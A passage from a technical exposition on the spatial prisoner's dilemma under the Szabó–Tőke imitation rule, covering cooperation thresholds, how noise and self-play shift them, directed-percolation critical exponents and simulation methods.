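- the two border players, where the defector leads by 0.10;
- the border cooperator and the second defector, where the cooperator leads by 0.95;
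- the second cooperator and the border defector, where the cooperator leads by 0.90.

Szabó and Fáth report preliminary simulations of this ring. When K is above a certain value, cooperators take over if b is below a threshold greater than 1, and defectors take over if b is above it. At lower K, both survive over a range of b. Szabó and Fáth also cite Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco, who used proportional imitation on rings and found that cooperators could survive with four to about 64 neighbours, over a range of b that narrowed as the number of neighbours grew.

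Cooperators die out on the simplest ring because a cooperator at the border with defectors has only one neighbour who could support it. A one-dimensional arrangement does not by itself rule out their survival.

### A flat front on the square lattice

Suppose all four premises hold, and cooperators fill one side of a straight line on the square lattice while defectors fill the other. A cooperator at the front has cooperators to its left, to its right and behind it, so it earns 3. The defector facing it has one cooperating neighbour and earns 1.05. If the defector compares itself with the cooperator, it switches to cooperation with probability 0.992. If the cooperator compares itself with the defector, it switches to defection with probability 0.008. Judging by these probabilities, the cooperators should advance and rarely lose ground.

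Each conversion, however, alters the payoffs around it.

| Player | Earns before the conversion | Earns after it |
|---|---|---|
| The defector that converts | 1.05 | 1 |
| The front cooperator it copied | 3 | 4 |
| The defectors to its left and right | 1.05 | 2.10 |
| The defector on its far side | 0 | 1.05 |

The newcomer has only one cooperating neighbour, and its three defecting neighbours now all earn more than it does. When it compares its payoff with that of one of the two defectors beside it, it reverts to defecting with probability 0.94. Its total rate of reverting, including comparisons with the defector on its far side, is about 0.60 per sweep.

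The defectors beside the new cooperator may also convert, since each still borders a front cooperator who earns 3. Together they convert at a rate of about 0.48 per sweep, so the new cooperator is somewhat more likely to revert than to gain a companion. If one of them does convert, the two new cooperators support each other and earn 2 each. The pair then gains a third member at a rate of 0.67 per sweep and loses one at a rate of 0.32. These rates leave out changes elsewhere along the front, but they suggest that a new row of cooperators is hard to start and becomes easier to extend once two or three adjacent players have converted.

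Conversions elsewhere along the front can also help the defectors. Suppose two new cooperators appear with one defector between them. That defector now has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3b, while the front cooperator behind it earns 3, so whenever b exceeds 1 the defector earns more and can spread into the cooperators' side. Szabó, Antal and colleagues, in *Spatial evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game with three strategies and external constraints*, analysed this configuration for players who copy a neighbour only if it earns strictly more, which is the Szabó–Tőke rule at K = 0. They found that such a defector can remove a whole layer of cooperators, whatever the value of b. In a population of only cooperators and defectors, the defectors won on a line, on the square lattice and on the cubic lattice. The players had fixed neighbours, copied their partners and added up their payoffs,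 and they had four neighbours on the square lattice and six on the cubic. Cooperators died out on both of these lattices even though all four premises held.

At K = 0.4, the squeezed defector leads the cooperator behind it by 0.15, so only 59% of the strategy changes between them turn the cooperator into a defector, compared with all of them at K = 0. Cooperators persist on the square lattice at b = 1.05 and K = 0.4. Near the point of extinction, they no longer hold long fronts. Szabó and Tőke saw them survive in scattered colonies that constantly changed size and position, and sometimes merged, split or vanished.

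Cooperators can survive with support from several neighbours, but that support does not guarantee survival, and comparing payoffs across a flat front poorly predicts the outcome. At K = 0.4, raising b from 1.05 to 1.10 lowers the probability that a defector at the front copies the cooperator facing it only from 0.992 to 0.991, yet cooperators persist at b = 1.05 and die out at b = 1.10.

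## The temptation threshold

Szabó and Fáth report simulations in which cooperators on the square lattice at K = 0.4 die out when the temptation b exceeds 1.07277. Cooperation therefore survives until a defector earns about 7% more from a cooperator than another cooperator would. Defectors die out below a second, lower threshold. Both thresholds depend on the noise, the number of neighbours and whether players also play themselves, and published values run from 0.95 to 1.85.

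### What persistence means

On an infinite lattice that starts as a random mixture, the defectors' share shrinks to zero when the temptation b is below the lower threshold, b_c1, and the cooperators' share shrinks to zero when b is above the upper threshold, b_c2. Between the thresholds, both shares settle at positive values that don't depend on the starting mixture, unlike the frozen patterns of Nowak and May's automaton.

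On a finite lattice, copying eventually eliminates one of the strategies, so simulations can measure only a temporary regime, which *How to simulate the quasi-stationary state* defines as the steady behaviour of the runs that have not yet ended. *Quasi-stationary simulation* describes how long this regime lasts in the contact process, a simple epidemic model that behaves like the imitation game near the game's thresholds. The infection's lifetime grows exponentially with the size of the system where the infection can sustain itself, but only logarithmically where it can't, because the number of infected sites then falls by a roughly constant factor per unit of time. Comparing lattices of different sizes is therefore a better test of whether cooperators persist at a given b than running a single lattice for longer.

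### The 1998 simulations

Szabó and Tőke ran lattices with 200 to 1,000 players on a side and kept K below 1. In their main version, players had four neighbours and also played themselves. At K = 0.1 the share of cooperators fell as b rose, reaching 0.515 at b = 1.4 and zero at b_c2 = 1.8472. Much of the fall came in steps near b = 4/3 and b = 3/2, which are break points of Nowak and May's model. The steps became sharper as K decreased, because at low K the probability of copying depends mostly on which player earns more and hardly at all on how much more.

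The step at b = 4/3 comes from pairs of defectors. A lone defector among cooperators earns 4b and its neighbours earn 4, so when b exceeds 1 a neighbour soon copies it. Each of the two defectors then has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3b. If b is below 4/3, this is less than the 4 earned by the cooperators around them, and one of the two soon becomes a cooperator again. Either defector may switch, so the one that remains is sometimes one site away from where the first began.

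At b = 1.222 and K = 0.1, Szabó and Tőke saw small gangs of defectors wandering across the lattice. Gangs that met could merge, and occasionally a gang split or vanished. Unlike the stationary gangs in Nowak and May's model, wandering gangs collide and thin out, so their number settles at the same level whatever the starting configuration.

At K = 0.5, defectors died out below b_c1 = 1.2687 and cooperators died out above b_c2 = 1.6644. The published text associates both values with the disappearance of cooperators, but defectors are the ones that disappear at 1.2687. For b between 1 and 1.2687, cooperators take over the whole lattice, although a defector still earns more from a cooperator than another cooperator would. Szabó and Tőke attributed this to random copying. At b = 1.2687, a lone defector earns 1.07 more than each of its neighbours, yet at K = 0.5 about one in ten of the strategy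 changes between them turns the defector into a cooperator. At K = 0.1, the proportion would be about 1 in 47,000.

Self-play explains more of the result than random copying does. With self-play, cooperators also take over a well-mixed population if b is below 1.25, so the lattice at K = 0.5 only raises the threshold for a complete takeover from 1.25 to 1.2687. The lattice also creates an upper threshold, above which cooperators die out, that the well-mixed population doesn't have.

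Szabó and Tőke also simulated players with eight neighbours and self-play. Both thresholds were lower than with four neighbours, and b_c2 was below 1.4 at K = 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5. The coexistence that Nowak and May saw at b between 9/5 and 2 therefore disappears, because random updating breaks up the straight fronts it depended on. Szabó and Fáth compared random updating, at K = 0.03, with simultaneous updating, both without self-play, and also found that random updating lowered the highest b at which cooperators survive. At low b, random updating helped cooperators by eliminating the solitary defectors that survive under simultaneous updating.

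Self-play also counts for less when a player has more neighbours. In the well-mixed population, the threshold for a complete takeover is 1 + 1/z, where z is the number of neighbours, so it is 1.25 with four and 1.125 with eight. This agrees with Szabó and Tőke's expectation that b_c1 approaches 1 as z grows.

### Thresholds without self-play

Most later work on the Szabó–Tőke rule leaves out self-play, and the thresholds are then much lower. With four neighbours and K = 0.4, Szabó and Fáth give b_c1 = 0.9520 and b_c2 = 1.07277. Only the part of this range above b = 1 is a weak prisoner's dilemma, because at lower b a player who meets a cooperator does better by cooperating. Between 0.9520 and 1, defectors would die out in a well-mixed population, but they persist on the lattice because a lone defector earns 4b and each of its neighbours earns only 3.

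| Population | Noise K | Defectors die out below | Cooperators die out above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square lattice, 4 neighbours, self-play | 0.1 | not measured, but less than 1.222 | 1.8472 |
| Square lattice, 4 neighbours, self-play | 0.5 | 1.2687 | 1.6644 |
| Square lattice, 8 neighbours, self-play | 0.02, 0.1, 0.5 | lower than with 4 neighbours | less than 1.4 |
| Well-mixed, 4 games, self-play | any | 1.25 | never |
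| Square lattice, 4 neighbours, no self-play | 0.4 | 0.9520 | 1.07277 |
| Well-mixed, no self-play | any | 1 | 1 |

The lower thresholds with and without self-play are closely related. Every cooperator next to a lone defector or a pair of defectors has three cooperating neighbours, so self-play raises its payoff from 3 to 4. Multiplying all payoffs and K by 3/4 returns this payoff to 3 without changing the copying probabilities. For small groups of defectors, a game with self-play is therefore equivalent to a game without it at three quarters of the b and K. Szabó and Tőke's threshold of 1.2687 at K = 0.5 becomes 0.9515 at K = 0.375, close to the 0.9520 that Szabó and Fáth report for K = 0.4. The match can't be exact because some cooperators beside larger groups have two defecting neighbours.

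There is no such conversion for the upper threshold. Near b_c2 the cooperators are in small groups, and self-play adds 1 to payoffs of about 0, 1 or 2. For example, at K = 0.5 and b = 1.5, each defector next to a pair of cooperators surrounded by defectors earns 1.5. With self-play the two cooperators earn 2 each, and 73% of the strategy changes between them and the defectors favour cooperation. Without self-play they earn 1 each and the figure is 27%. For a lone cooperator, the figures are 27% with self-play and 5% without.

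Nearly all of the difference between the thresholds of 1.6644 at K = 0.5 and 1.07277 at K = 0.4 comes from self-play, not from the added noise. The figure of 1.85 also depends on self-play, so it is not a general estimate of how much temptation cooperators on a square lattice can withstand. Without self-play, the threshold stays below about 1.1 at every level of noise.

### A sucker's payoff below zero

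All these thresholds are for S = 0, where a cooperator loses nothing by meeting a defector. Hauert and Szabó used the donor–recipient game. If the payoff for mutual cooperation is 1, the temptation is T = 1 + r and the sucker's payoff is S = −r, where r is the cost of cooperating divided by the net benefit (the benefit to the other player minus the cost). Their players had four neighbours and did not play against themselves, and K was 0.1. Cooperators died out at r = 0.02112, a temptation of 1.021. In the weak version at the same K, Szabó and Fáth show colonies of cooperators surviving at b = 1.036. A penalty of about 0.02 for being exploited therefore reduces the amount by which the temptation can exceed 1 by at least two fifths.

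In terms of costs and benefits, r = 0.02112 means that the benefit must be at least 48 times the cost for cooperation to survive. Hauert and Szabó compare this with W. D. Hamilton's rule, under which helping a relative evolves when relatedness exceeds the ratio of cost to benefit. Full siblings share half their genes, so the benefit need only exceed twice the cost. At this noise level, fixed neighbours support cooperation far less than close kinship does. The customary payoffs, rescaled to T = 2 and S = −1/2, are far beyond the threshold.

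Saif and Gade (2009), in *Dynamic Phase Transition in Prisoner's Dilemma on a Lattice with Stochastic Modifications*, varied S under a different rule. Each player played against itself and its eight neighbours, and all players copied the best scorer nearby at the same time. In one variant, each cooperator also turned into a defector with probability p in every round. At b = 1.05, cooperation collapsed when p reached 0.2708 with S = 0, 0.268 with S = −0.01 and 0.1318 with S = −0.5. Lowering S made cooperation collapse at a smaller p, but the share of cooperators still fell over time as nearly the same power law.

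### Extinction as a phase transition

Just below b_c2, the scattered colonies of cooperators persist if new ones form at least as fast as old ones disappear. The same is true of the gangs of defectors just above b_c1. The contact process, which the mathematician T. E. Harris proposed in 1974 as a toy model of epidemics, works in much the same way. Infected sites on a lattice infect their neighbours at one rate and recover at another. A healthy site can catch the infection only from a neighbour, just as a defector can become a cooperator only by copying a neighbouring cooperator. If the infection rate is too low, the epidemic ends and can't restart.

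Physicists describe such an extinction as a phase transition, a sharp change in the state of a large system as some quantity passes a critical value. Some transitions are abrupt. In the imitation game the share of cooperators falls continuously to zero, and close to the threshold it follows a power law:

ρ ≈ A (b_c2 − b)^β

The factor A depends on the model, but the exponent β is the same for a large class of models. The class is named after directed percolation, a model of fluid seeping in one direction through a random network of channels. On a two-dimensional lattice β is about 0.583, so halving the distance to the threshold cuts the share of cooperators by only a third. Above b_c1, the share of defectors follows the same law, with b − b_c1 as the distance.

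Szabó and Tőke fitted β = 0.56 ± 0.03 at the upper threshold for K = 0.1. For K = 0.5 they found 0.59 ± 0.03 at the upper threshold and 0.62 ± 0.05 at the lower one. Hauert and Szabó got 0.57 ± 0.03 with S below zero. All four values agree, within their uncertainties, with 0.583, the value for directed percolation in two dimensions. They rule out the values for one and three dimensions, 0.276 and 0.813, and the value of 1 that would apply if clustering played no part. β = 1 does occur when players are connected at random instead of on a lattice.

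At K = 0.1 there was no clear power law near the lower threshold. Szabó and Tőke attribute this to the rates at which gangs move, split and disappear, which depend very strongly on b when K is low. For example, two paired defectors earn 3b each, while the cooperators around them earn 4. Raising b by 0.01 increases the odds in the pair's favour by 35% at K = 0.1, but by only 6% at K = 0.5. A simple power law in b appears only over a range in which these rates change roughly in proportion to b, and at K = 0.1 that range is very narrow.

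The correlation length and the relaxation time also follow power laws near the threshold, growing without limit as b approaches it. The correlation length is the distance over which players' strategies are still related, and the relaxation time is roughly the number of sweeps the lattice needs to settle down. At the threshold itself, the decline of cooperators and the growth of single colonies follow power laws in time t. *Universal scaling behavior of non-equilibrium phase transitions* collects the exponents. The last column holds for four or more dimensions, according to *Nonequilibrium Critical Phenomena and Phase Transitions into Absorbing States*, and it also describes populations without spatial structure.

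| Quantity | Varies as | Exponent in two dimensions | Exponent without spatial correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the rare strategy | (distance to threshold)^β | 0.583 | 1 |
| Correlation length | (distance to threshold)^(−ν⊥) | 0.733 | 1/2 |
| Relaxation time | (distance to threshold)^(−ν∥) | 1.295 | 1 |
| Share at the threshold, from a random start | t^(−α) | 0.451 | 1 |
| Chance that a single colony still exists | t^(−δ) | 0.451 | 1 |
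| Average size of a colony, counting extinct ones as zero | t^θ | 0.230 | 0 |
| Mean squared radius of surviving colonies | t^(2/z) | 1.133 | 1 |

Only three of these numbers are independent. For example, α = β/ν∥ and z = ν∥/ν⊥. The values for two dimensions are numerical estimates, since nobody has an exact solution.

Hans-Karl Janssen and Peter Grassberger conjectured in the early 1980s that these exponents hold for a very broad range of models. *Recent advances in percolation theory and its applications* (2015) lists four conditions. The transition must be continuous and lead into a single absorbing state. One positive quantity, such as the share of cooperators, must describe the transition. Interactions must be short-ranged. The model must have no special features, such as an extra symmetry or permanent random differences between sites. The conjecture has a great deal of numerical support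 but no rigorous proof.

The imitation game appears to break only the condition of a single absorbing state, since all cooperators and all defectors are both absorbing. Szabó and Tőke called this a curiosity of their model. Villegas and Meloni (2026), in *Directed percolation in higher-order social dilemmas*, explain why it makes no difference. When the temptation exceeds 1, a few defectors in a cooperative population multiply, so the all-cooperator state is unstable and has no effect when cooperators are close to extinction. The payoffs also treat the two strategies differently; otherwise the model would be in the same class as the voter model, which has other exponents. Saif and Gade's game has only one absorbing state, because cooperators there spontaneously defect, and its extinction follows nearly the same exponents.

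Villegas and Meloni also show why the details of the game drop out. Divide the population into cells of many players each, and let ρ be the share of cooperators in a cell. When cooperators are rare and payoff differences are small compared with K, ρ in the two-player game changes as follows:

∂ρ/∂t = g₁ρ − g₂ρ² + D∇²ρ + σ√ρ η

The term g₁ρ represents the growth or decline of cooperators when they are too rare to affect each other, and −g₂ρ² represents the loss that sets in as they become more common and give defectors more to exploit. D∇²ρ represents the spread of cooperation into neighbouring cells by copying. In the last term, η is random noise and σ sets its strength. The noise is multiplied by √ρ because the number of chance gains and losses in a cell is proportional to the number of cooperators there. The same equation describes the contact process.

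If each player adds up the payoffs of z games, then g₁ = zS/(2K) and g₂ = z(T − 1 + 2S)/(2K). The payoffs, the noise and the number of neighbours affect only these coefficients, which determine where the threshold lies, while the exponents come from the form of the equation. Clustering inside the cells changes the effective coefficients, so these formulas can't predict the threshold on a lattice. They would put it at S = 0 for every temptation above 1.

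Some properties of the extinction do depend on the details of the model. Saif and Gade measured the probability that a player who starts as a defector has never cooperated by time t. At the threshold, this probability fell as t^(−1.73) when cooperators defected permanently and as t^(−2.24) when they defected for only one round. Other models in the class have exponents of 1.5 to 1.6.

### Locating a threshold

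The usual way to locate a threshold relies on the power law. Researchers run the simulation at several values of b close to the expected threshold, wait until the share of cooperators stops drifting, and average it over a long period. They then guess b_c2 and plot the logarithm of the share against the logarithm of b_c2 − b. If the guess is right, the points lie on a straight line with slope β rather than on a curve. Hauert and Szabó did this with 160,000 players at first and a million close to the threshold, and lengthened the averaging period from 10,000 to a million sweeps. Szabó and colleagues used lattices of up to 2,000 by 2,000 players.

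These sizes are necessary because the correlation length and the relaxation time both grow near the threshold, and the lattice must be much larger than the correlation length and the run much longer than the relaxation time. The exponents imply that reducing the share of cooperators to a tenth of its present value requires bringing b about 52 times closer to the threshold, which makes the correlation length 18 times larger and the relaxation time 166 times longer. A simulation of the same quality then needs 18 times as many players along each side of the lattice and 166 times as many sweeps, or about 54,000 times as much computation. When Szabó and Fáth wrote their review in the 2000s, measuring a share of about 1% accurately could take several weeks on a PC.

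Small lattices make the threshold look too low. If 1% of the players on a lattice of 100 by 100 cooperate, there are 100 cooperators in a few colonies, and they can all die out by chance at a value of b where cooperators would survive on a larger lattice. Hauert and Szabó warn against such accidental extinctions. Runs that are too short make the threshold look too high, because they end while the number of cooperators is still falling, and the remaining cooperators are counted as survivors. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, found this fault in an earlier survey of spatial games by Hauert. For the random copying rules, its runs were more than ten times too short for lattices of that size to reach a steady state, so its figures were inaccurate.

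Another method does not require the steady state. At the threshold, the share of cooperators falls as t^(−0.451), so it drops to about 35% of its value each time the elapsed time t grows tenfold. If b is slightly below the threshold, the share eventually levels off, and if b is slightly above, it falls faster than the power law. The estimate of the threshold is therefore the b at which a log-log plot of the share against time stays straight longest. On a finite lattice, the plot stays straight only until t is about L^z, where L is the number of players on a side and z = 1.766, so a side ten times longer gives about 58 times as many usable sweeps.

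### Spreading from a single cooperator

Simulations can also start from the other extreme, with one cooperator in a lattice of defectors, and be repeated many times. Each run records whether any cooperators remain, how many there are, and how far they have spread. At the threshold, the proportion of surviving runs, the average number of cooperators over all runs, and the distance spread all follow power laws in time. Most runs end quickly and take little computing time, but very few last long enough to be informative. Of the colonies that survive 1,000 sweeps, only about one in eight survives 100,000. If the simulation stops before any colony reaches the edge, the result is the same as on an infinite lattice.

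Saif and Gade had to start with five cooperators in a cross, because under their copying rule a single one disappears at once. They did 12,000 runs on a 512 by 512 lattice. Their exponents were 0.434 ± 0.005 for survival, 0.232 ± 0.004 for the number of cooperators and 1.114 ± 0.003 for the squared radius. Only the second agrees with directed percolation within the error bars, although they say all three do. The expected values for the other two are 0.451 and 1.133. The differences are small, and the most likely explanation is that the stated errors don't include the uncertainty in the threshold.

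Villegas and Meloni ran a much larger test in October 2026, using the Szabó–Tőke rule on a triangular lattice, where each player has six neighbours. They set the temptation to 1.1 and K to 1, with summed payoffs and no self-play, and looked for the critical S instead of the critical b. In one game, neighbours played in pairs, and in the other, they played in threes on the lattice's small triangles. In the three-player game, a cooperator earned 1 with two cooperators, 1/4 with one cooperator and one defector, and S with two defectors. A defector earned 1.1, 1/2 and 0 against the same co-players.

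They started from a single cooperator on lattices with 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 players on a side and ran them for up to 10,000, 30,000 and 100,000 sweeps respectively, so that no colony reached the edge. They did 460 million runs of the two-player game and 46 million of the three-player game. They took the threshold to be the S at which log-log plots of the survival probability and the number of cooperators against time became straight at late times. All three lattice sizes gave the same S. As an independent check, they started with half the players cooperating and followed the decline in cooperation for up to a million sweeps on the largest lattice.

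The critical S was 0.03754 in the two-player game and 0.26239 in the three-player game, each with an uncertainty of 0.00001.

| Measurement at the threshold | Two-player game | Three-player game | Directed percolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival of a colony, δ | 0.44 ± 0.01 | 0.45 ± 0.01 | 0.4505 |
| Number of cooperators, θ | 0.22 ± 0.02 | 0.23 ± 0.02 | 0.2295 |
| Squared radius, 2/z | 1.135 ± 0.002 | 1.134 ± 0.002 | 1.1325 |
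| Decline from a random start, α | 0.45 ± 0.03 | 0.44 ± 0.03 | 0.4505 |

This is stronger evidence than the 1998 fits, which measured only β, because it covers two more independent exponents and the simulations extend over several powers of ten in time. Replacing pairs with groups of three made the critical S seven times larger but left the exponents unchanged within the errors, which confirms that exponents and thresholds behave differently.

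The critical values of S are positive, so both are outside the prisoner's dilemma. With T = 1.1 and S = 0.03754, the two-player game is a snowdrift game, in which a player does better to cooperate with a defector than to defect. In a well-mixed population, cooperators survive whenever S is above zero. Roca and colleagues give their share in any snowdrift game as S/(S + T − 1), which is 27% at these payoffs. On the triangular lattice at the same payoffs, cooperators are about to die out. Fixed neighbours harm cooperators in this case, whereas on the square lattice at K = 0.4 and S = 0 they allow cooperators to survive temptations up to 1.07277.

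The exponents apply only where cooperators die out gradually. Villegas and Meloni's theory also predicts that, when three-player games reward cooperators enough, cooperation can collapse abruptly and return only if enough players cooperate at the start. They confirmed this in well-mixed populations and on random networks, but did not test it on a lattice.

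## How noise moves the threshold

The threshold varies with K, and 1.07277 is its value at K = 0.4. In 2005 Szabó and colleagues measured the upper threshold b_c2 at many levels of noise on a square lattice with four neighbours, S = 0 and no self-play. It was highest at about K = 0.32 and fell towards 1 as K went to zero or to infinity. Cooperators therefore do best when players make occasional mistakes in whom they copy. They lose all the benefit of fixed neighbours if players never make mistakes or if payoffs hardly influence whom they copy.

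| Noise K | Cooperators die out above b = |
|---|---|
| towards 0 | 1 |
| 0.0841 | 1.03 |
| about 0.32 | 1.078 (the maximum) |
| 0.4 | 1.07277 |
| 1.151 | 1.03 |
| towards infinity | 1 |

The maximum of 1.078 comes from *Selection of noise level in strategy adoption for spatial social dilemmas* (Szolnoki, Vukov and Szabó, 2009). The two entries for b = 1.03 come from Szabó and Fáth, who held b fixed and varied the noise K. Everyone defected when K was below 0.0841. Above that, the share of cooperators rose to a peak and then fell, reaching zero again at K = 1.151. Near both phase transitions, the share followed the power law of directed percolation, with distance from the transition measured in K instead of b.

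Moderate noise widens the range of b in which cooperators and defectors coexist, both above and below 1, so it helps whichever strategy would lose without fixed neighbours. The lower threshold b_c1 also tends to 1 at both extremes of K, and it drops to 0.940 in between. When b is below 1, the game is a stag hunt, and there moderate noise lets defectors survive.

### Too little noise

A small block of cooperators can illustrate why careful copying harms cooperation. Suppose four cooperators form a two-by-two block among defectors, with b = 1.05. Each cooperator has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2. Each defector beside the block touches one cooperator and earns 1.05, so it will probably switch to cooperation if it compares its payoff with that neighbour's.

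If the defector to the right of the lower right-hand cooperator converts, the defector directly above it then has two cooperating neighbors, the newcomer and the upper right-hand corner of the block, and earns 2b, or 2.10. This second defector must also convert for the block to become a rectangle of six, but the higher-earning of the two cooperators it might copy, the one at the corner, still earns only 2.

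| Probability that the defector copies | K = 0.01 | K = 0.1 | K = 0.4 | K = 1.2 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defector with 2.10, corner cooperator with 2 | 0.00005 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Defector with 1.05, block cooperator with 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Defector with 1.05, cooperator with 3 on a flat front | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.55 |

The corner cooperator's payoff is only 0.10 below the defector's, but at K = 0.01 that gap is enough that the defector almost never copies it. At K = 0.4 the same gap hardly matters, while the larger gaps in the other two rows still affect imitation nearly as much as they did at K = 0.01.

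The newcomer is likely to revert to defection soon, because it earns 1, less than each of the three defectors around it. If one counts only this reversion and the conversion of the defector above, the defector converts first about one time in five at K = 0.4, one time in nine at K = 0.1, and one time in 66,000 at K = 0.01.

This argument doesn't prove that cooperators die out at low noise, because the corner cooperator might gain a third cooperating neighbour on its other open side. It would then earn 3 and could convert the defector at any K. The evidence for extinction comes from the simulations, including those at K = 0, in which squeezed defectors wore away flat fronts of cooperators.

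In both the corner and the squeezed-defector cases, a cooperator and a defector have the same number of cooperating neighbours, k, and the defector leads by (b − 1)k. At b = 1.05 this lead is between 0.05 and 0.15. If the cooperator has one more cooperating neighbour than the defector, it leads by 0.90 or 0.95. The payoff gaps are therefore either small or large, and the best K lies between the two sizes. At K = 0.32, the cooperator's strategy replaces the defector's in 42% of the strategy changes between them when both have two cooperating neighbours, and in 95% when the cooperator has two and the defector has one. With K close to zero, it would do so in none of the changes in the first case and practically all of them in the second. Neighbours with equal numbers of cooperating neighbours are common because borders are irregular.

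If even contests decide whether cooperators survive at low noise, the threshold there should depend only on the ratio of b − 1 to K, which sets the odds in those contests. The few available numbers fit this. At b = 1.03 cooperators need K to be at least 0.0841, a ratio of 0.36. Szabó and Fáth show colonies close to extinction at K = 0.1 and b = 1.036, which gives the same ratio. The pattern fails at higher noise. For K = 0.32 it predicts a threshold of about 1.11, but the actual threshold is 1.078. At that noise level, the outcomes of contests with larger payoff gaps have also started to become less certain.

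Vukov, Szabó and Szolnoki (2006), in *Cooperation in the noisy case*, explain the optimum in much the same way. Occasionally a player "irrationally" copies a neighbouring cooperator who earns less, and this extends the cluster. They add that loops in the network weaken the effect. They simulated players on a random regular graph, where everyone has four neighbours but the connections are random, so short loops are rare. The threshold again tended to 1 at both extremes of K and peaked near K = 0.37. Cooperators withstood more temptation than on the square lattice.

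In the corner example, the defector touches two members of one cluster only because four adjacent sites on the lattice form a square. Without loops, a defector that touches two cooperators must lie between two separate clusters. Even contests still occur at the tip of a branch, where a cooperator has one cooperating neighbour and earns 1, while a defector that touches only this cooperator earns b. The tip can't grow reliably without some noise, which is why an optimum also appears on a network without squares.

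### The comparison with coherence resonance

Some physical systems also respond best to a moderate amount of noise. In stochastic resonance, noise helps a system follow a weak periodic signal. In coherence resonance there is no such signal, and the system's own pulses are most regular at a moderate noise level. Szabó and Fáth compare the peak in cooperation to coherence resonance because no periodic signal drives the game.

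An experiment by Matjaž Perc (2006) further supported the comparison. Perc set K very low and added a random number between −σ and σ to the payoffs. As σ grew, the share of cooperators rose and then fell, in curves very similar to those for K. Random payoffs act much like a larger K, so this is probably the same optimum and not a second phenomenon. In 2004, Arne Traulsen and two colleagues had found a related effect with a different learning rule. Weak external noise raised the frequency of the strategy that the game disfavoured. The effect was strongest at intermediate intensity and also appeared in games other than the prisoner's dilemma.

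The comparison with coherence resonance is limited. *Coherence* refers to regularity in time, which *Three-state coevolutionary game dynamics with environmental feedback* (2025) measures in two standard ways for a game in which players and their environment affect each other. The first is the height of the main peak in the frequency spectrum relative to its width, and the second is the spread of the intervals between spikes divided by their average length. At the resonant noise level, the first is at its highest and the second at its lowest. In the Szabó–Tőke game, the quantity that peaks is the average share of cooperators, which does not measure regularity in time. Perc and Marhl (2006), in *Evolutionary and dynamical coherence resonances in the pair approximated prisoner's dilemma game*, describe the effect of payoff noise as resembling classical coherence resonance, with something else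 in place of the order in the dynamics.

Cooperation ends at sharp thresholds on either side of its peak rather than fading gradually. The peak disappears on networks where overlapping triangles of neighbours extend through the whole population.

The term "coherence resonance" is still used. *Enhancement of cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma with a coherence-resonance effect* (Tanimoto, 2016) applies it to two further models, one in which players make mistakes when they act and one in which they see payoffs with random noise added. The term adds little to the explanation based on large and small payoff gaps.

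### Too much noise

A large K weakens selection but not random fluctuations. Villegas and Meloni separate the two for a group of Ω players in which a share ρ cooperate. Selection acts through the tanh factor of the well-mixed equation, while chance adds fluctuations in ρ with variance ρ(1 − ρ)/Ω per sweep. This variance does not depend on K, because the two copying probabilities always add to 1. For a payoff difference of 1, the tanh factor falls from 0.85 at K = 0.4 to 0.39 at K = 1.2 and 0.05 at K = 10.

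Weak selection alone would not bring the threshold down to 1. If it favoured cooperators, a large enough population would still eventually shift toward cooperation. Cooperators die out at any b above 1 because weak selection favours defectors, no matter how the cooperators cluster.

When K is much larger than all payoff differences, the probability that X copies Y is close to

1/2 + (E_Y − E_X)/(4K)

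The first term describes random copying, and the second describes the influence of the game. A border pair is a cooperator and a defector who are neighbours. Strategies change only within border pairs. Since the influence of the game is now proportional to the payoff difference, the share of cooperators grows on average only if the cooperators in these pairs earn more than the defectors.

A border pair is a cooperator and a defector who are neighbours. Random copying determines how many cooperating neighbours each of the two has on average. If a player with z neighbours switches type, and m of those neighbours were of the opposite type, then m border pairs disappear and z − m new ones appear. A player's chance of switching is proportional to m, so the number of border pairs holds steady only if the members of border pairs have z/2 opposite neighbours on average.

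With four neighbours this average is 2. If defectors in border pairs have 1.5 cooperating neighbours on average, the cooperators must have 2.5 defecting neighbours to bring the overall average to 2. That leaves them with 1.5 cooperating neighbours, the same as the defectors. The two are equal for any other starting number too, so clustering gives cooperators, on average, only as many cooperating neighbours as the defectors beside them. A cooperator earns 1 from each cooperating neighbour and a defector earns b. Each defector in a border pair has at least one cooperating neighbour, so defectors earn more on average whenever b exceeds 1.

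Takiguchi and Hasegawa (2026), in *Analytical Framework for the Approximate Master Equation*, use the same steady-state relation to derive a general equation for pairwise comparison under weak selection. Their method keeps track of how many neighbours of each type players have. With the payoffs 1, b, 0 and 0, the equation becomes

dρ/dt = −[(b − 1)/(2zK)] ⟨m(z − m)⟩

Here m is the number of defecting neighbours of a cooperator, and the angle brackets denote the sum of m(z − m) over all cooperators, divided by the population size. The product is zero for a cooperator whose neighbours are all of one type and positive for any other, so the bracket is positive as long as some cooperator has neighbours of both types. The share of cooperators therefore falls if b is above 1 and rises if b is below 1, which is the same threshold as in a well-mixed population.

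Takiguchi and Hasegawa use the donor–recipient game as their example. In this game, the rate of change depends on the cost but not on the benefit, because cooperators and defectors in border pairs receive equally many benefits on average, and only cooperators bear the cost. Cooperators would therefore decline however large the ratio of benefit to cost.

They tested this by averaging 1,000 simulation runs on a random network of 100,000 players with four neighbours each, using a benefit of 2, a cost of 1 and K = 300. According to their formula, the ratio of cooperators to defectors should shrink by a factor of e about every 225 sweeps, so a population with 50% cooperators should fall to 27% after 225 sweeps. The simulations agreed closely with the formula.

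On the square lattice, random copying makes patches of a single strategy grow very slowly, so border pairs become rarer. By the same count as before, the defectors in these pairs then have slightly more cooperating neighbours than the cooperators do, so the correction makes things worse for cooperators.

Fixed neighbours can even speed up their decline. If one uses Takiguchi and Hasegawa's simplest approximation for the bracket, the equation for four neighbours is

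dρ/dt ≈ −[(b − 1)/(3K)] ρ(1 − ρ)(1 + 2ρ)

whereas the well-mixed equation at large K is dρ/dt = −[2(b − 1)/K] ρ²(1 − ρ). The network removes cooperators faster once they make up less than a quarter of the population. In the well-mixed population the decline slows as cooperators become rare. On the network, a defector in a border pair always has a cooperator next to it, and the share of cooperators shrinks by a constant proportion per sweep.

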